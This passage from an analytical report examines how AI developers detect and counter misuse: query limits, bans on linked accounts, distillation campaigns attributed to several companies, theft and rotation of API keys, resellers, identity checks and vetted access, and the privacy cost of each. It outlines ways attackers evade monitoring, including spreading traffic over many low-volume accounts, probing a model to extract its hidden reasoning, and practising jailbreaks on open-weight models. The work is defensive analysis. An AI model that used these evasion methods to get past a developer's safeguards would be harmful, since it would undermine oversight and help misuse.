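
**Query limits.** A developer can limit the number of requests without judging their content. If an automated search needs 20,000 queries and each account can send 100 a day, the attacker needs 200 days with one account or one day with 200 accounts. Limits therefore mostly push attackers into using many accounts, which gives the developer a chance to find links between them. Business customers have legitimate reasons to send far more than 100 requests a day, so they need higher limits, which make their accounts more attractive to steal.

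Neither rule does much against someone who receives a finished jailbreak from somebody else. That person has no failed attempts to count and may need only ten answers. The developer's best chance is to detect whoever found the jailbreak, then search past conversations, if it has kept them, for other people who used the same method.

### What developers say they have banned

Anthropic reports every six months how many accounts it has banned. It banned 1.1 million in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025, later update), and 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). In that last period, it received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans.

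Anthropic reversed about 3% of the bans that people appealed, or 0.1% of all bans. The other 99.9% weren't necessarily correct, because fewer than 4% of banned accounts led to an appeal, and someone banned by mistake may move to a competitor instead. But many of the accounts were presumably disposable ones that nobody would bother to defend. The totals also mix very different offences, including use from countries that Anthropic doesn't serve, so they are a poor measure of the number of dangerous users.

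The case studies are more informative, though they cover far fewer accounts. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to analyse. OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025).

Developers use outside information as well as classifiers to find these people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says the company began investigating a scam operation in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp. OpenAI banned the accounts and blocked new registrations, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*. In another case, Russian-speaking criminals posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel, which helped OpenAI link ChatGPT accounts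 to them. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes the malware they were building.

Some harm is visible only across many conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps whose users paid to exchange messages. About three-quarters of the profiles were Claude posing as a person, and the operators sent roughly 2.36 million messages through it in two weeks. Their standing instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange showed that anyone was being cheated of money, so a classifier that reads one exchange at a time would have had little evidence of the fraud. Anthropic banned the operators' accounts, including many throwaway ones.

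### What scale does for the attacker

An attacker who finds one working method can use it many times. If someone hides an instruction on a page that a million users' AI agents read, and the instruction works 1% of the time, the attacker hijacks 10,000 agents. On a service with 1,000 users, the same method would hijack ten. But the larger attack puts the same text into a million sessions on the developer's servers. If the developer notices it early, it can block the page for everyone, much as Safe Browsing does.

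Widely shared jailbreaks have a similar weakness, because developers may block their exact wording. Timm and colleagues expected this had already happened to well-known jailbreaks, so they rewrote the public ones they collected.

The largest documented campaigns are attempts at *distillation*, or training one model on another's answers. Distillation is often legitimate, but Anthropic and OpenAI forbid competitors to do it covertly with their models. It requires an enormous number of answers, which gives developers plenty to detect. Anthropic attributes campaigns in 2026 to several Chinese companies, and its figures allow a rough estimate of how heavily each one used its accounts.

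| Company, according to Anthropic | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million in a day | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu | 770,609 in 10 days | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 in 20 days | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 in 10 days | 5,380 | About 6 |

An account that sends 860 requests a day stands out, at least among personal accounts, but one that sends six looks ordinary, so the developer has to find it by connecting it to other accounts. Anthropic looks for irregular activity in account metadata, tries to trace a whole network to one organisation, and then acts against the network instead of banning accounts one by one. OpenAI also bans entire networks, removing thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战*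 (2026).

These attributions come from the accused companies' competitors. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for linking people associated with Moonshot to part of one campaign. But the size and pattern of the traffic matter more to a defender than who sent it.

The campaigns also show that a developer can notice an attack and still fail to stop it. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's hidden reasoning. Claude's safeguards rejected most of them, leaving a clear series of failed attempts, but the company still found some techniques that worked and used them in a larger attack. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, and believes that Alibaba trained three versions of its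 Qwen model on such material.

Developers have therefore also tried to make each answer less useful to attackers. Claude and OpenAI's models show users a summary of their reasoning instead of the full text. 新智元 reports that OpenAI tested the effect by training one copy of a small model on the summaries and another on the full reasoning, and the copy trained on the full reasoning generally scored higher on hacking tests. Attackers responded by looking for ways to recover the full reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first signs of one such effort to early July 2026. The operators manipulated the model's interactions to reproduce the reasoning and did not break the encryption.

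### New accounts and stolen ones

A persistent attacker who loses one account to a ban can return with another. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it had traced to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. OpenAI describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that came back after an earlier ban.

Bans can still make attacks more expensive. If an account costs *a* dollars and lasts for *m* queries, it adds *a* ÷ *m* dollars to *c*, the cost of each query in the break-even condition. A $10 account adds a tenth of a cent per query if it lasts for 10,000 queries, but 50 cents if the developer closes it after 20. A slow ban therefore adds little to the attacker's costs, however many accounts the developer eventually closes.

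Stolen access is a more serious problem. Business customers use a model through an *API key*, a secret code that lets their software send requests billed to them. Criminals collect these keys in large numbers. One group downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys and passwords that programmers had left inside. A thief uses the model for free, and the activity appears to come from the key's owner.

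Two of Anthropic's cases suggest how long attackers can keep using stolen keys. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking political activist used only stolen keys for a month, switching between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' own. Disabling a stolen key also interrupts the owner's business, so the developer has a reason to be careful, which gives the thief more time.

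Resellers make both problems worse. They buy or steal access, pool it and sell it to people who can't or don't want to open an account. Hundreds of customers may share one account, so a rule that counts flags per account could combine one customer's attack with other customers' harmless requests. Anthropic found that some of these services also save their customers' conversations and sell them. One group that advertised cheap access to Claude secretly connected its customers to a different model and stole their Claude logins.

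In these cases, Anthropic banned accounts, shared information with other companies and sometimes notified the authorities. A ban leaves the reseller with the keys stolen from other developers.

### Identity checks and vetted access

A developer can make new accounts harder to get by asking users to prove who they are. Anthropic began doing this for a few uses in 2026, according to the copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. It can require a check when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail.

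Criminals already get around identity checks on other services. One group in Anthropic's report automated the identity steps when it opened accounts on financial exchanges and marketplaces. It also sent victims to a lookalike site that passed their details to the real identity check. The victims completed a genuine verification, and the group took over the verified sessions. On an AI service, this trick would put an innocent person's name on the attacker's account. Identity checks also don't stop an attacker who uses a stolen key, because the key's owner is a real customer.

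The false-positive calculation also applies to identity checks. A developer that demanded identity documents from everyone the single detector flagged would collect them from about a million innocent people to check 990 attackers.

With vetted access, the developer gives its model's most dangerous abilities only to people and organisations it has approved. It can then investigate each alarm, because it is watching a much smaller group instead of looking for a few attackers among a billion users. A toxicologist with approved access could also avoid the flags that ordinary users get.

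The early evidence is encouraging but limited. Anthropic reports no distillation attempts against its restricted Mythos models, though it can report only the attempts it notices. A Russian-speaking criminal seeking an unreleased Claude model attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to the model. None worked, but the criminal stole working API keys from one of the companies. Attackers could get in through any approved partner, so the developer's protection depends partly on its partners' security.

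### The cost to privacy

| Measure | What the developer needs | Innocent people most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Counting failed attempts | Stored conversations linked to an account | Specialists whose work looks dangerous |
| Query limits | A count of requests | Heavy users |
| Bans on linked accounts | Payment, device and network details | People who share a card or network with an attacker |
| Identity checks | Identity documents | People without papers, or with good reason to stay anonymous |
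| Vetted access | Details of an organisation and its work | Independent researchers and small companies |

Query limits are by far the least intrusive defense and also the easiest to evade, since an attacker can use more accounts. Linking accounts takes more information and can produce false matches. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes Russian users who disguised their locations with VPNs, but many people with nothing to hide do the same.

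Anthropic's report illustrates how much an investigator can learn. The company found that Moonshot had secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude. One customer, who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model, had uploaded surveillance data about a single person, gathered from cameras in Chengdu, China. Anthropic could describe the analysis they wanted and concluded that the customer probably had links to the Chinese military. Neither the customer nor the person on camera had agreed to deal with Anthropic.

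Governments can also demand the data a developer stores. US agencies can ask a company to preserve a user's data for 90 days while they seek legal authority to obtain it, and can use national security letters to request limited information about a user's identity. Anthropic received between 0 and 99 national security letters, orders and directives in 2024. A developer could reduce this risk by deleting ordinary conversations quickly and keeping only flagged ones for longer, but it could not then search far back for people who had used a newly discovered jailbreak.

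### Practising where the developer cannot see

An attacker can avoid most of this monitoring by practising on an open-weight model first. Timm and colleagues did part of their preparation this way. They used a jailbroken copy of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write harmful test requests, and open-weight models to rate them, because closed models often refused.

How much this weakens the developer's advantage depends on whether a method that works on one model also works on another. In the FAR.AI test, some techniques raised the success rate on both weaker models and in every field, while others helped only in some cases. None of the universal jailbreaks for those models was universal on the two stronger ones. An attacker who practised on a weak model would therefore still have had to do a lot of work on the strong ones, where their developers could see it.

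The experiment by McKenzie and colleagues is less reassuring. Their attack, developed without access to the target, succeeded 33% of the time. At that rate, an attacker needs only about three attempts on average, too few to trigger a rule of five flags. The experiment used a test system, and a developer can make it harder for attackers to practice elsewhere by keeping its classifiers private. Still, a developer should not assume that every serious attacker will first fail hundreds of times on its servers.

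Attackers can also go to another company. Zhipu tried to extract Claude Fable's hacking abilities, then gave up and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model. Anthropic says Zhipu's employees chose these models because they thought the safeguards were weaker. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), some attackers use different models for different parts of their work, so no single developer sees the whole operation.

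Developers have started to share information about such people, as OpenAI did after the lead from WhatsApp. This makes it harder for someone banned by one company to continue at another. It also spreads personal data, and if companies acted on each other's bans without checking them, a person flagged by mistake could lose access to every leading model.
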